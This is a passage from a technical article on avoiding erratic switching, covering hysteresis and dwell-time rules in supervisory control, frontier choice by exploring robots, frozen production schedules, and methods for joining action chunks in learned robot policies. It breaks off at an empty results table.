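Control engineers combine a margin with accumulated evidence when they choose between whole controllers. Suppose a robot arm picks up objects of unknown weight, and no single controller handles both the lightest and the heaviest well. The engineer designs several controllers, each for a particular weight, and pairs each with a model that predicts how the arm would move with that weight. A program called a supervisor keeps a running score of each model's squared prediction errors. It can score every model from the same measurements, although only one controller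 moves the arm at a time.

Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, reasons that the model with the lowest score best describes the arm, so its controller should work best. But a supervisor that always followed the lowest score could chatter between the controllers of two similar models. Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992), in *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, studied a remedy that Middleton and colleagues had published in 1988. The supervisor keeps the current controller until another model's score is lower by a fixed amount.

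A fixed amount is hard to choose, because the scores depend on the units and on how far the arm moves. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, analysed a rule with a proportional margin. If $J_q$ is the current controller's score, the supervisor switches to the controller with the lowest score when

$$(1+h)\min_p J_p\le J_q.$$

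With $h=0.5$, the rule switches when the current score reaches 1.5 times the lowest. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change when it switches, so engineers call it scale-independent. *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) applied the rule to a real crewless boat.

A proportional margin fails when scores are near zero, because even a tiny difference is then a large percentage. Hespanha and colleagues therefore add a small positive constant to every score. A route planner with a 5% margin has the same weakness. Its margin is 5 seconds with 100 seconds to go, but only half a second with 10 seconds to go. If two routes still tie then and the errors are as large as before, the robot will change route at 36% of replans. Setting the margin to a percentage or a fixed number of seconds, whichever is larger, avoids this.

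### Why the switching stops

Suppose that scores never fall and that the correct model's score stays below some limit. When the supervisor selects controller $q$, $q$ has the lowest score, so the score of its eventual replacement is already at least as high. The supervisor drops $q$ when the score of $q$ reaches $1+h$ times the replacement's score. Since the replacement's score can't have fallen in the meantime, each period in use multiplies the score of $q$ by at least $1+h$.

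The supervisor can select $q$ again only if $q$ has the lowest score, which can't exceed the correct model's score. Once $q$ has been in use for enough periods, its score stays above that limit. The same is true of every other controller that the supervisor keeps dropping, so the number of switches is finite.

For $n$ controllers, Hespanha and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$1+n+\frac{n}{\ln(1+h)}\ln R,$$

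where $R$ is the correct model's score at the end divided by the lowest score at the start. With three controllers, $h=0.5$ and $R=20$, the limit is 26 switches. Raising $h$ to 1 lowers it to 16.

The supervisor may settle on a controller designed for a different weight. The proof guarantees only that the final controller's score stays bounded. Morse shows that, under further conditions on the system, a bounded score is enough to bring the output to its target.

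The argument also requires a model that matches the arm exactly, with no noise or disturbances. With noise, even the correct model makes errors forever, so its score has no limit. Engineers then let old errors fade:

$$J_p(t)=\varepsilon+\int_0^t e^{-2\gamma(t-s)}e_p(s)^2\,ds,$$

where $e_p$ is the prediction error of model $p$, $\gamma$ is the rate of forgetting and $\varepsilon$ is the small constant. Scores can now fall, and switching typically never stops. However, Hespanha and colleagues show that, apart from a fixed number of extra switches, the average time between switches is at least

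$$\frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\gamma n}.$$

A larger margin or slower forgetting makes switches rarer. With three controllers, $h=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$ per second, the average is at least 3.4 seconds.

### When two stable controllers are unstable together

Limiting the rate of switching matters because switching can make a system unstable even if every controller in the bank is stable. Suppose a machine has two errors, $x$ and $y$, which change at each step as follows:

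| | New $x$ | New $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | $0.5x+2y$ | $0.5y$ |
| Controller 2 | $0.5x$ | $2x+0.5y$ |

Either controller, used alone, brings both errors to zero, although one error may grow at first. The next table starts from $x=0$ and $y=1$.

| Step | Controller 1 throughout: $x$, $y$ | Alternating, starting with controller 1: $x$, $y$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0, 0.50 | 2.0, 0.50 |
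| 2 | 2.0, 0.25 | 1.0, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9.0, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1.0, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |

Controller 1 turns an error in $y$ into a larger error in $x$ before it reduces both. Controller 2 does the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. When they alternate at every step, each enlarges the error that the other has just created, and neither runs long enough to reduce it. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, describe frequent switching in such cases as adding energy faster than the system can absorb it.

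A minimum dwell time solves the problem. In this example, the errors shrink if each controller stays in use for at least five steps. If the controllers alternate every four steps, the errors still grow, though slowly.

*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) calls the task of finding the shortest safe interval between switches the dwell-time problem. One way to calculate a safe interval uses Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its target. Each controller $p$ has its own measure, $V_p$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If $V_p$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\lambda$ while controller $p$ is in use, then after $\tau$ seconds it is at most $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ times its starting value.

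At a switch, the system's state stays the same but the measure changes, since the next controller has a different one. Suppose that no measure is ever more than $\mu$ times another for the same state. One period in use followed by one switch then multiplies the measure by at most

$$\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

The system approaches its target if this factor is below 1, which requires

$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

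With $\mu=4$ and $\lambda=0.5$ per second, the dwell time must exceed $1.386/0.5$, or about 2.8 seconds. At 2 seconds the factor is 1.47, so the calculation does not guarantee stability. At 4 seconds the factor is 0.54, so the measure falls by at least 46% in each round.

The time between switches need only meet this condition on average. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a system can tolerate some switches in quick succession if it switches slowly enough over the long run. The supervisor with an average of at least 3.4 seconds between switches would therefore satisfy a 2.8-second requirement without a timer. (Hespanha and Morse write the decay rate as $2\lambda$, so anyone who takes $\lambda$ from their paper must double it before using the formula above.)

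The formula gives a safe dwell time, which may be longer than necessary. If one measure works for every controller, $\mu=1$ and the formula allows switching at any speed. Otherwise, the dwell time depends on which measures the engineer finds. Hafstein and Tanwani (2023), in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, developed a computer search for better measures and obtained shorter dwell times than other methods in some of their examples.

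### Margin or timer

A dwell time limits how often a system switches but doesn't improve the decision. When the timer runs out, a planner with two tied options and no margin will still switch at half of its comparisons. A margin filters out small differences but sets no firm minimum time between switches, so a few large errors can cause several switches in a row. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that engineers can combine the two.

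A minimum time before switching is more dangerous than a margin. Hespanha and colleagues warn that the current controller's performance may become unacceptable before the timer allows a switch. In some nonlinear systems, the state can grow without limit in that time. With a margin, the supervisor can respond as soon as a large error appears in the scores.

Even a short dwell time helps the robot at the two corridors. If it has to drive for 3 seconds before reconsidering, its chosen corridor is by then 6 seconds better than the other. With the errors assumed above, the chance of turning back at the next replan is about 1 in 90,000. A timer helps less when driving doesn't give the chosen route a lead, for instance when both routes share their first 50 metres.

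### Choosing goals for exploring robots

A robot mapping an unknown building has to choose a new goal repeatedly. The candidates usually lie on frontiers, the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space. The robot can wait until it reaches one goal before choosing the next, or it can reconsider on the way.

Kulich, Kubalík and Přeučil (2019), in *An Integrated Approach to Goal Selection in Mobile Robot Exploration*, describe earlier experiments by Amigoni and colleagues in which a robot did better when it reconsidered its goal at a fixed frequency than when it waited until arrival. Performance generally improved as the frequency rose, but it worsened at high frequencies because the computation became too demanding and the robot oscillated between goals, which lengthened its path. The best frequency was 0.6 Hz, or one decision every 1.7 seconds.

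Waiting until arrival to choose a new target wastes time because a robot can often see the area around a frontier before it gets there. With a sensor range of 5 metres and a speed of 0.5 m/s, it might spend the last 10 seconds of a trip driving towards an area it has already mapped.

The calculation for the two corridors suggests why a moderate decision frequency reduces oscillation. Suppose one frontier is straight ahead, another is directly behind, and they are equally attractive when the robot sets off. If the robot next decides after 1.7 seconds, the frontier ahead has a lead of about 3.3 seconds, and noise has a 0.9% chance of reversing the choice. At 10 Hz, the lead at the next decision is only 0.2 seconds, and the chance is 44%. A lower decision frequency acts as a short dwell time. Kulich and colleagues suggest running steering and obstacle avoidance in a separate thread, so the robot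 can still do both at a higher frequency.

Some exploration programs also use a margin. Kulich and colleagues mention one that adds a "hysteresis gain" to the value of goals near the robot. This is weaker than a margin for the current goal, because two nearby frontiers on opposite sides of the robot both receive the bonus, and the robot can still switch between them.

A fixed dwell time suits exploration poorly because goals lie at such different distances. Ten seconds is too long for a goal 3 seconds away and may be too short for one at the far end of the building. *MEF-Explore* (Pongsirijinda, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a method for teams of robots that can exchange maps only at close range, includes a "duration-adaptive" module intended to avoid giving robots too many goals in a short period. In tests with real robots, the method explored 21.32% faster than the baseline and had a 16.67%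 higher success rate. Those figures don't isolate the effect of the adaptive durations, because the method also changes how the robots share maps and rank frontiers. A separate test of the module against a good fixed frequency would be more useful for designing a switching rule.

### Writing the exceptions

A margin is dangerous when the current route has just become blocked. Many planners add a penalty to a blocked route instead of ruling it out. If a pallet adds an estimated 4 seconds to the left corridor, a robot with a 5-second margin will keep driving towards the pallet. Averaging delays the switch further. If the estimate jumps by 20 seconds when the pallet appears but the robot averages its last 100 estimates, the average takes 2.6 seconds to rise by more than 5 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 2.6 metres in that time. A dwell time of 2.8 seconds can do as much harm by delaying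 the switch.

The program should therefore check for exceptions before it applies the margin or the timer. It can run these rules in order and act on the first one that applies:

1. If continuing is unsafe, stop at once. A stop order from a person belongs here too.
2. If the current route is impassable or its goal no longer has any value, choose the best remaining option immediately.
3. If the current option is doing much worse than predicted, ignore the dwell time but still require the margin.
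4. If the dwell time has passed and a rival is better by the margin, switch.
5. Otherwise, continue.

The second rule also lets an exploring robot abandon a frontier that it has already mapped from a distance. For the third rule, the engineer has to define "much worse", for example as a predicted arrival time 10 seconds later than it was at the last switch.

*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) describes a supervisor with an exception much like the third rule. An early-stopping rule lets it switch more aggressively when the current controller is destabilizing the system. The paper compares it with a conventional supervisor by simulating an unstable system whose response to its input could be anywhere from 1 to 40 times a reference strength. The simulation starts with the weakest of 21 candidate models, although the strongest is correct. Without control, an error in this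 system would grow by about half in 0.2 seconds, the conventional supervisor's dwell time. The conventional supervisor has the advantage that it stops switching once it finds a suitable controller. The researchers tuned both supervisors for this one scenario, so the simulation illustrates the value of an early exit but doesn't show how often it would help elsewhere.

Exceptions to the margin can bring back the dithering it was meant to prevent. Suppose a sensor falsely reports a blocked corridor in 1% of readings, at ten readings a second. If the robot took a detour after a single report of a blockage, it would turn round needlessly about every 10 seconds. Requiring three such reports in a row reduces this to about once in 28 hours if the errors are independent, and delays the detour by only 0.2 seconds. The robot should still brake at the first report, because an unnecessary stop does much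 less harm than a collision.

The program also has to record why it left a route, or the robot may head back into the blocked corridor, as one in the Nav2 discussion did. The planner can mark the corridor as blocked until the robot detects that it is clear or a set time has passed. After that, the robot can use the corridor again, but it switches back only if that route beats the current one by the full margin.

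## Freezing the near part of a production schedule

Margins and timers stabilize a machine's current action. In a factory, the later parts of a plan also need to be stable, because people act on them in advance. They buy steel and arrange overtime for work that won't start for another month, so changing the plan for week five can waste money spent in week one.

Many manufacturers use a master production schedule, which lists how many of each finished product to make each week. Every week, planners drop the week that just ended, add a new one at the far end, update the forecasts and recalculate the schedule. Material requirements planning (MRP) software then uses the schedule to work out which parts to order and when.

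A small change to the master schedule can cause much larger changes in the orders for parts. Suppose a plant plans to build 100 bicycles in week 6 and has exactly the 200 wheels it needs. A customer then orders one more bicycle, which leaves the plant two wheels short. The plant makes wheels in batches of 500, so the software schedules another batch, which needs 16,000 spokes. If the spokes take longer to arrive than the time remaining, the order for them is already late when the software creates it. Production planners call frequent, disruptive changes of this kind schedule nervousness.

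Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, distinguish two causes of schedule changes. The forecast effect comes from revised demand figures for weeks already in the plan. The horizon effect occurs even if those figures never change, because each new week added to the end of the plan can alter the best way to group production into runs.

Suppose a product sells 100 units a week, each production run costs 800 to set up, and storing a unit for a week costs 1. The plant has enough stock for week 1 and plans four weeks ahead, so it schedules a run of 300 in week 2 to cover weeks 2 to 4. A week later, the plan also includes week 5, and the cheapest option is now a run of 400.

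The end of the plan can matter even more when two options nearly tie. In one planning problem from *Factory-simulator* (2026), a test environment for manufacturing decisions, the software chose between a purchase of 176 and one of 32. Lowering the multiplier on leftover stock's value from 1.01 to 1.00 reversed its choice.

### The instability index

A common measure of nervousness adds up the changes in planned quantities between successive schedules and divides by the number of orders:

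$$I=\frac{1}{S}\sum_k\sum_t\left|Q_t^{k}-Q_t^{k-1}\right|.$$

Here $Q_t^k$ is the quantity planned for week $t$ in the $k$th schedule, and $S$ is the number of orders in the new schedules. The sum covers only weeks that appear in both schedules. The table shows three ways to revise a schedule over three weeks.

| Schedule | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Total change | Orders | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
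| Original | 100 | 0 | 80 | – | 2 | – |
| Resize both orders | 90 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Delay the first order | 0 | 100 | 80 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Combine the orders | 180 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 1 | 160 |

The index counts the delayed order twice, once in the week it leaves and once in the week it enters. Combining the orders scores highest partly because the index then divides by only one order. *Measuring Master Production Schedule Stability Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu, 1988) proposed a version that gives nearer weeks more weight, since people have less time to adjust to changes in them.

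Resizing both orders doesn't change the dates of the production runs, while the other two revisions add or cancel a run. Researchers therefore distinguish quantity-oriented from setup-oriented nervousness. *A graph-based heuristic for the non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing problem under penalty costs* (2024) also uses this distinction. A plant whose main difficulty is finding crews for changeovers should count added and cancelled runs as well as changes in quantity.

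### Five remedies compared

Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986), in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, tested five remedies by simulation:

- Freezing forbids changes to part of the schedule.
- Lot-for-lot ordering makes or buys only what each period needs at the levels below the finished product, so one extra bicycle requires two extra wheels instead of 500.
- Safety stock absorbs small changes in requirements.
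- Forecasting beyond the horizon gives the planner an estimate of the demand that the current plan leaves out.
- A change cost makes the planner count each alteration to the old schedule as an expense.

They varied the batching rule, the length of the horizon, the set-up and storage costs, and the structure of the product. Under most conditions, the best strategies were freezing the schedule and adding a cost for changing it, while safety stock and lot-for-lot ordering were not cost-effective.

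However, the simulations included only the horizon effect. Demand, supplies and delivery times were known in advance, so safety stock had little to protect against. Later work with uncertain demand still gives little reason to use safety stock to reduce nervousness. In the simulations in *The impact of safety stock on schedule instability, cost and service*, raising safety stock beyond a certain level often made schedules less stable and always increased costs. Inderfurth (2024) reports in *Analytical Planning Stability Research* that in mathematical models of a single product with steady random demand, the stock level that protects customers from shortages has no effect on stability.

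### How much to freeze

Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu simulated freezing in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (1987). They varied the length of the planning horizon, the length of the freeze and the method of freezing. One method fixes everything in the next few weeks, and the other fixes the next few orders, however far ahead they are. Freezing orders gave better results than freezing weeks. Freezing up to half the horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions.

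Longer freezes can be expensive because they leave the planner too few open weeks to group production efficiently. With the costs from the earlier example, the cheapest pattern is a run of 400 every four weeks, which costs an average of 350 a week. If the plant plans eight weeks ahead and freezes the first four, it can still see four weeks of demand when it fixes the size of each run. The table shows the effect of longer freezes.

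| Weeks frozen out of eight | Size of each run | Average cost per week |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 400 | 350 |
| 5 | 300 | 367 |
| 6 | 200 | 450 |
| 7 | 100 | 800 |

The limit here is half the horizon only because the horizon is twice the best interval between runs. With a 12-week horizon, the plant could freeze eight weeks at no extra cost. Planners choosing a freeze should therefore check how many weeks remain open, as well as what share of the horizon is frozen.

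Uncertain demand adds a second cost, because a frozen plan can't respond to new orders. Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, distinguish the frozen interval from the replanning interval. A plant that freezes six weeks of its schedule and replans every two weeks has four frozen weeks left at each replan, and freezes two more. A longer freeze reduces the cost of changes but requires more safety stock, because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Manufacturing would like long freezes, while marketing would like short ones so it can accept late orders.

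Lin and colleagues calculated costs for eight combinations of product structure, change cost and forecast error. The length of the freeze affected total cost, but the effect of the replanning interval depended on the situation. The size of the forecast errors mattered less than the product's structure, its total lead time and the cost of changes, so planners with poor forecasts don't necessarily need a very different freeze. Even with high change costs, a longer freeze combined with more frequent replanning could be economical. Zhao and Lee (1993) had found in simulations that less frequent replanning worked better. A long freeze may explain part of the difference, because it confines each replan to later weeks, which fewer people have prepared for.

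Planners can also freeze the dates of orders and leave the quantities open. *A comparison of non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing strategies* (Dural-Selcuk, Kilic and colleagues, 2016) compares this with fixing both in advance, for a single product with random demand. It cites Tunc and colleagues (2013), who found that fixing only the dates did nearly as well as deciding everything after seeing the current stock, while fixing both dates and quantities did rather poorly. But when Dural-Selcuk and colleagues recalculated plans with fixed dates and quantities in every period and executed only the first decision, so that nothing stayed frozen, the cost came close to the optimum.

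Ordering on fixed dates makes plans much more stable. Inderfurth describes a measure that equals 100% when no planned run appears or disappears between one plan and the next. Ordering on fixed dates scores 100%, provided there is always some demand. Ordering whenever stock falls below a threshold can score as little as 45% when demand varies widely, and 61% when it varies less. The score is lowest when the minimum order equals the average demand for one period, because the plan then includes an order in the next period that is canceled if demand is even slightly below the forecast.

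### Charging for changes instead

A change cost is a penalty for departing from the previous plan, the third kind of penalty described in the section on model predictive control. Early models penalized only added production runs. Kazan and colleagues also penalize cancelled runs and each unit added to or removed from a run, with higher penalties for nearer weeks. Keeping a planned run of 300 units may then be cheapest, even though the weeks it covers now need only 280.

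Freezing a week is the same as setting an infinite charge for changing it. A finite charge can have the same effect if it exceeds the most that a change could save. Suppose storing a unit costs 1 a week and delivering it late costs 10 a week. For production due at the start of the last $n$ weeks of the plan, the charges per unit must satisfy

$$\text{charge for a reduction}>n,\qquad \text{charge for an increase}>10n.$$

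Suppose storing a unit costs 1 per week and delivering it late costs 10 per week. With four weeks left, removing an unneeded unit saves at most 4 in storage, and adding a missing one saves at most 40 in lateness. Charging more than 4 for each unit removed and more than 40 for each unit added therefore freezes that week's production. A single charge of 5 for either change would block every reduction but still allow many increases.

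A charge that freezes a week in one plan may not do so in the next, because the thresholds rise to 5 and 50 if the plan looks one week further ahead. They are also higher when cancelling a run saves a whole set-up, or when capacity released by one product can be used to make another. A planner that wants a firm guarantee should use a freeze. A lower charge is useful where exceptions are acceptable. For example, a charge of 15 for an increase blocks an increase that would avoid one week's lateness but allows one that would avoid two weeks' lateness.

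### An agrochemical company's plans

Forel and Grunow, in *Stochastic programming in master production scheduling*, tested a different approach with data from a large pesticide producer, covering 55 products, 13 raw materials and four years of strongly seasonal demand. Their stochastic model plans for several possible levels of demand instead of a single forecast. It can also group products that run on the same production lines into families and reserve capacity for each family, leaving the choice of product until later.

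The table compares simulations of these models with the company's own past plans. Nervousness here is the total change between successive plans as a percentage of the planned quantity.

| | Company | Single forecast | Stochastic, no families | Stochastic, four families |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demand met | 90.7% | 83.7% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Inventory cost (company = 100) | 100 | 46.7 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
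| Planning nervousness | 54.5% | 34.4% | 53.9% | 31.0% |
| Raw-material nervousness | 60.7% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 12.9% |

The model with four families cut planning nervousness by about 40% and raw-material nervousness by about 80%, while meeting more demand with less stock. The drop in planning nervousness came from the families, since the stochastic model without them, which also planned for several levels of demand, had about as much planning nervousness as the company. Part of that drop may come from the measure, which ignores swaps between products in the same family. Forel and Grunow consider such swaps harmless because the products share production lines and can follow one another without cleaning.

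The 80% figure also calls for caution because Forel and Grunow made the comparison with raw-material orders they had reconstructed from the company's production plans and stock levels, rather than the orders suppliers actually received. Planning with a single forecast reduced raw-material nervousness even further, but met much less demand.

Freezing raw-material orders made them steadier but increased stock, and the researchers settled on a two-month freeze. Freezing production was more expensive. At every plant capacity they tested, freezing production for just one month out of twelve led to higher inventory costs and less demand met than either stochastic model without a freeze. The finding that a plant can cheaply freeze half its horizon therefore does not apply to a plant with such uncertain demand.

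### What simulations leave out

Recent research has moved towards rescheduling only when necessary. Zheng, Li and Li (2025), in *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* (revised October 2026), study chemical plants where breakdowns and delays become known only hours or days ahead. Their program estimates how likely the disturbances known so far are to affect each planned batch, and reschedules, starting from the old schedule, when the risk becomes unacceptable. On four benchmark problems, this gave lower long-term costs and less nervousness than making a new schedule at fixed intervals. Rescheduling more often did not always reduce costs.

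These were also simulations, in which the factory carries out whatever schedule it is given, whereas people in a real factory make adjustments. *How Periodic Forecast Updates Influence MRP Planning Parameters* (2024) notes that planners often draw on safety stock manually to cope with late changes in demand, which the standard MRP calculation does not do. The pesticide company's planners met more demand than the single-forecast model, which Forel and Grunow attribute to the planners' expertise, but the planners also held more than twice as much stock by value. *The planning bullwhip*, a case study of one company, looks for the causes of unstable plans in human and organizational factors, which most scheduling models omit.

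A freeze also binds only the company that adopts it. In *Metrics development for the visualisation and prediction of material delivery schedule variations*, Jonsson, Kjellberg and Bystedt (2025) analysed several years of real delivery schedules from four European car-parts suppliers. Customers in this industry may update their schedules several times a day, and a late change can fall inside the supplier's frozen period. Jonsson and colleagues propose plotting the error in planned quantities against the time left until delivery, because an average may not show when the changes arrive. A customer that changes its orders in the final week causes far more trouble than one that makes the same total change earlier.

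Simulations can't show how people respond to a freeze. Buyers who trust the schedule may stop ordering extra parts just in case, which would make freezing more valuable than it is in the simulations. Or sales staff may arrange exceptions by telephone, so that the schedule looks stable while the work keeps changing. A plant can check by recording the published schedule, what it actually made, and every override with the reason for it. If overrides in the frozen weeks rise after the freeze begins, some of the changes once made in the planning software are now being made outside it.

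## Joining successive action chunks in learned robot policies

Factories freeze the near part of a schedule because people have prepared for it. Many learned robots also commit to the near part of their plans, but they do so because they can't replan fast enough and because committing often makes them more successful. These robots run a policy, here a neural network trained to imitate recorded human demonstrations. The policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs an action chunk, a sequence of actions that often covers a second or less. Robotics papers usually write $H$ for the number of actions in a chunk (the planning horizon) and $s$ for the number the robot executes before switching to the next chunk (the commitment length).

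### Why policies output chunks

A robot arm controlled at 50 Hz needs a new action every 20 ms, but the networks that choose the actions can take much longer to run. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites one robot model that took 46 ms just to process its input, and a larger one that took 321 ms per prediction even after other researchers had optimized it for speed. Predicting a chunk of actions at once spreads that time over all of them.

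Errors also compound, because a policy learns only from situations the demonstrators encountered. A small mistake takes the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where its next mistake is likely to be larger. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* that a policy which decides only once every $k$ steps has fewer chances to drift. With about ten minutes of demonstrations, their two-armed robot learned tasks such as inserting a battery, with 80–90% success.

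The demonstrations are hard to imitate one action at a time. Someone opening a drawer may pause at the handle before pulling. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the latest image can't tell how long it has already waited. A chunk can contain the whole pause. People also do the same task in different ways, for instance with the left or right hand.

### Left, right or straight ahead

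Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network trained to minimize squared error would predict the average, 0, and steer the robot straight into the obstacle.

Many recent policies avoid this by using diffusion or flow matching, which refine random noise in several steps into a chunk that resembles the demonstrations. Depending on the initial noise, the chunk may go left or right.

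Either chunk would get the robot past the obstacle. But if the robot draws a new chunk at every step and executes only its first action, it may switch back and forth between left and right. If both sides are equally likely and the draws are independent, ten successive chunks would all go the same way only once in 512 times. The risk is greatest just before the routes split, because once the robot is well to the left, its position resembles only those in the demonstrations that went left.

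A switching margin doesn't directly help, because the policy doesn't estimate the cost of either route. Executing more of each chunk makes the robot switch less often, but the next chunk can still take the other route.

### Averaging overlapping chunks

Zhao and colleagues smoothed the joins with temporal ensembling:

1. At every step, predict a new chunk from the latest observation.
2. Store each predicted action under the moment for which it is meant.
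3. Collect all the actions stored for the present moment and number them $i=0,1,2,\dots$ from the oldest prediction to the newest.
4. Execute their weighted average, with weights $w_i=e^{-mi}$.

Temporal ensembling averages only predictions for the same moment, which avoids the distortion that an ordinary smoothing filter causes by averaging actions meant for different moments. The oldest prediction has the most weight, and a smaller $m$ gives new observations more influence.

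It works well when the chunks roughly agree. At the obstacle they may not. If the older chunk goes left, the newer one goes right and $m=0.1$, the robot executes

$$\frac{-1+0.905}{1+0.905}\approx-0.05,$$

which is almost straight ahead. Averaging in committed-horizon control has the same weakness.

Black and colleagues tested temporal ensembling on 12 simulated tasks in Kinetix that involve throwing, catching and balancing. It did poorly even when predictions took no time, which they attribute to the fact that the average of several valid actions may not itself be valid. On real robot arms with an extra 100 ms of delay, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

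### Choosing a chunk that matches the last one

Bidirectional decoding, which Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bidirectional Decoding*, selects one chunk instead of averaging several. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw several chunks from the trained policy, and as many from a weaker copy saved early in training.
2. Measure how far each chunk departs from the one chosen at the previous step:

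$$L_B=\sum_{\tau}\rho^{\tau}\left\|a^{\text{new}}_{t+\tau}-a^{\text{old}}_{t+\tau}\right\|,$$

where $\rho$ makes distant actions count less.

3. From each policy's chunks, keep the few with the smallest departure as references.
4. Give each of the trained policy's chunks a second score, which is lower the closer it is to that policy's references and the further it is from the weaker copy's.
5. Choose the chunk with the lowest total score and execute its first action.

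$L_B$ penalizes ready-made candidate chunks for departing from the previous plan. The robot picks a complete left or right chunk, so it never steers between the two. The second score helps it avoid sticking with a poor chunk.

Drawing many candidate chunks makes it likely that at least one follows the current strategy. If one chunk in ten does, 16 draws have an 81% chance of including one. Bidirectional decoding with 16 draws and replanning at every step raised average performance on seven simulated tasks by 32% relative to a single draw.

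In one test, the extra draws doubled the prediction time from 13 to 26 ms. Black and colleagues found that bidirectional decoding took 2.3 times as long as their own method with a much larger model.

### Planning the next chunk while moving

That method, real-time chunking, addresses the delay in predicting a chunk, a problem the other two don't solve. If predicting a chunk takes $d$ control steps, its first $d$ actions are out of date by the time the robot receives them. The robot could stop and wait, but the pauses slow it down and change how it moves. If it keeps executing the old chunk, it may have to change direction abruptly when the new one arrives, for example if the old chunk passes above an obstacle and the new one passes below it.

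Real-time chunking makes the new chunk fit the actions that the robot will execute in the meantime:

1. After the robot has executed a minimum number of actions from its current chunk, take the latest observation and start predicting the next chunk in the background.
2. Estimate the delay $d$ as the longest of the recent delays.
3. Fix the new chunk's first $d$ actions to those the robot will execute from the old chunk during the prediction.
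4. Fill in the rest, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph, while pulling it towards whatever remains of the old chunk.
5. Switch to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The strength of the pull on action $i$ is

$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-s\\[4pt] 0 & i\ge H-s\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With 16 actions in a chunk, a delay of 4 and a commitment length of 5, the first four actions have a weight of 1, and the weights of the next seven fall from 0.71 to 0.01. The last five are unconstrained because the old chunk doesn't reach that far. At each refinement step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and corrects the difference according to these weights. Fixing only the actions within the delay worked less well, especially with short delays, because the new chunk could still differ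 in strategy from the old one.

Black and colleagues ran 480 trials on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. They increased the prediction delay by as much as 200 ms. The robot did not slow down when it used real-time chunking, but it got steadily slower when it paused between chunks. Even with the pauses excluded, it finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes.

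### Learning to continue a chunk

The corrections in real-time chunking raise the model's prediction time from 76 to 97 ms and push the policy to do something it wasn't trained to do. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead train the network to continue a chunk that has already begun. They pick a random delay $d$, give the network the first $d$ actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise, and penalize errors only in the remaining actions.

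In real-robot tests, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 ms and did about as well as the original method at building boxes and making espresso. In Kinetix, it beat the original method at delays of two steps or more. But it uses only the fixed actions from the old chunk.

Several methods published in 2026 are meant to improve on this. For example, *CT-VAM*, a paper on efficient robot control, adds noise to the overlapping actions during refinement so that the network receives the same mixture of noise and action as in training.

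*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Legato, which trains the network with a gradual pull towards known actions, strong at the start of the chunk and fading to zero. Liu, Yu and colleagues were concerned about what they call spurious switching, in which the robot changes strategy between chunks for no good reason. In one bowl-stacking run they show, a robot using real-time chunking kept changing which bowl to grasp and which arm to use, whereas with Legato it kept to one bowl and one arm. The table shows average completion times on five real tasks.

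| Task | Real-time chunking | Legato | Time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack bowls | 52.9 s | 42.7 s | 19% |
| Pour things into a bowl | 95.1 s | 75.7 s | 20% |
| Put items in a box | 35.5 s | 30.4 s | 15% |
| Open a drawer | 26.0 s | 21.8 s | 16% |
| Fold a towel | 25.9 s | 20.0 s | 23% |

On the pouring task, a robot trained with the simpler method of Black, Ren and colleagues took 81.7 seconds. So about two-thirds of the time Legato saved on that task came from learning continuation during training, which both methods do, and the remaining third came from Legato's particular design. With two other robot models, Legato reduced the time for the same task by only 5% and 7%.

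*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fault. While the network processes a new observation, the robot is still executing actions based on an older one, so its movements no longer quite fit what it sees. Joining the chunks smoothly does not correct this. The paper's method, REMAC, excludes the first part of each chunk from the training objective and gradually replaces demonstrated actions with the policy's own predictions, so the policy learns to recover from imperfect earlier actions.

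In Kinetix with a four-step delay, REMAC raised the success rate from 45% to 78%. The next table shows the average share of each task that a real arm completed, over 30 trials per method and task.

| Method | Easy grasp | Medium grasp | Hard grasp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
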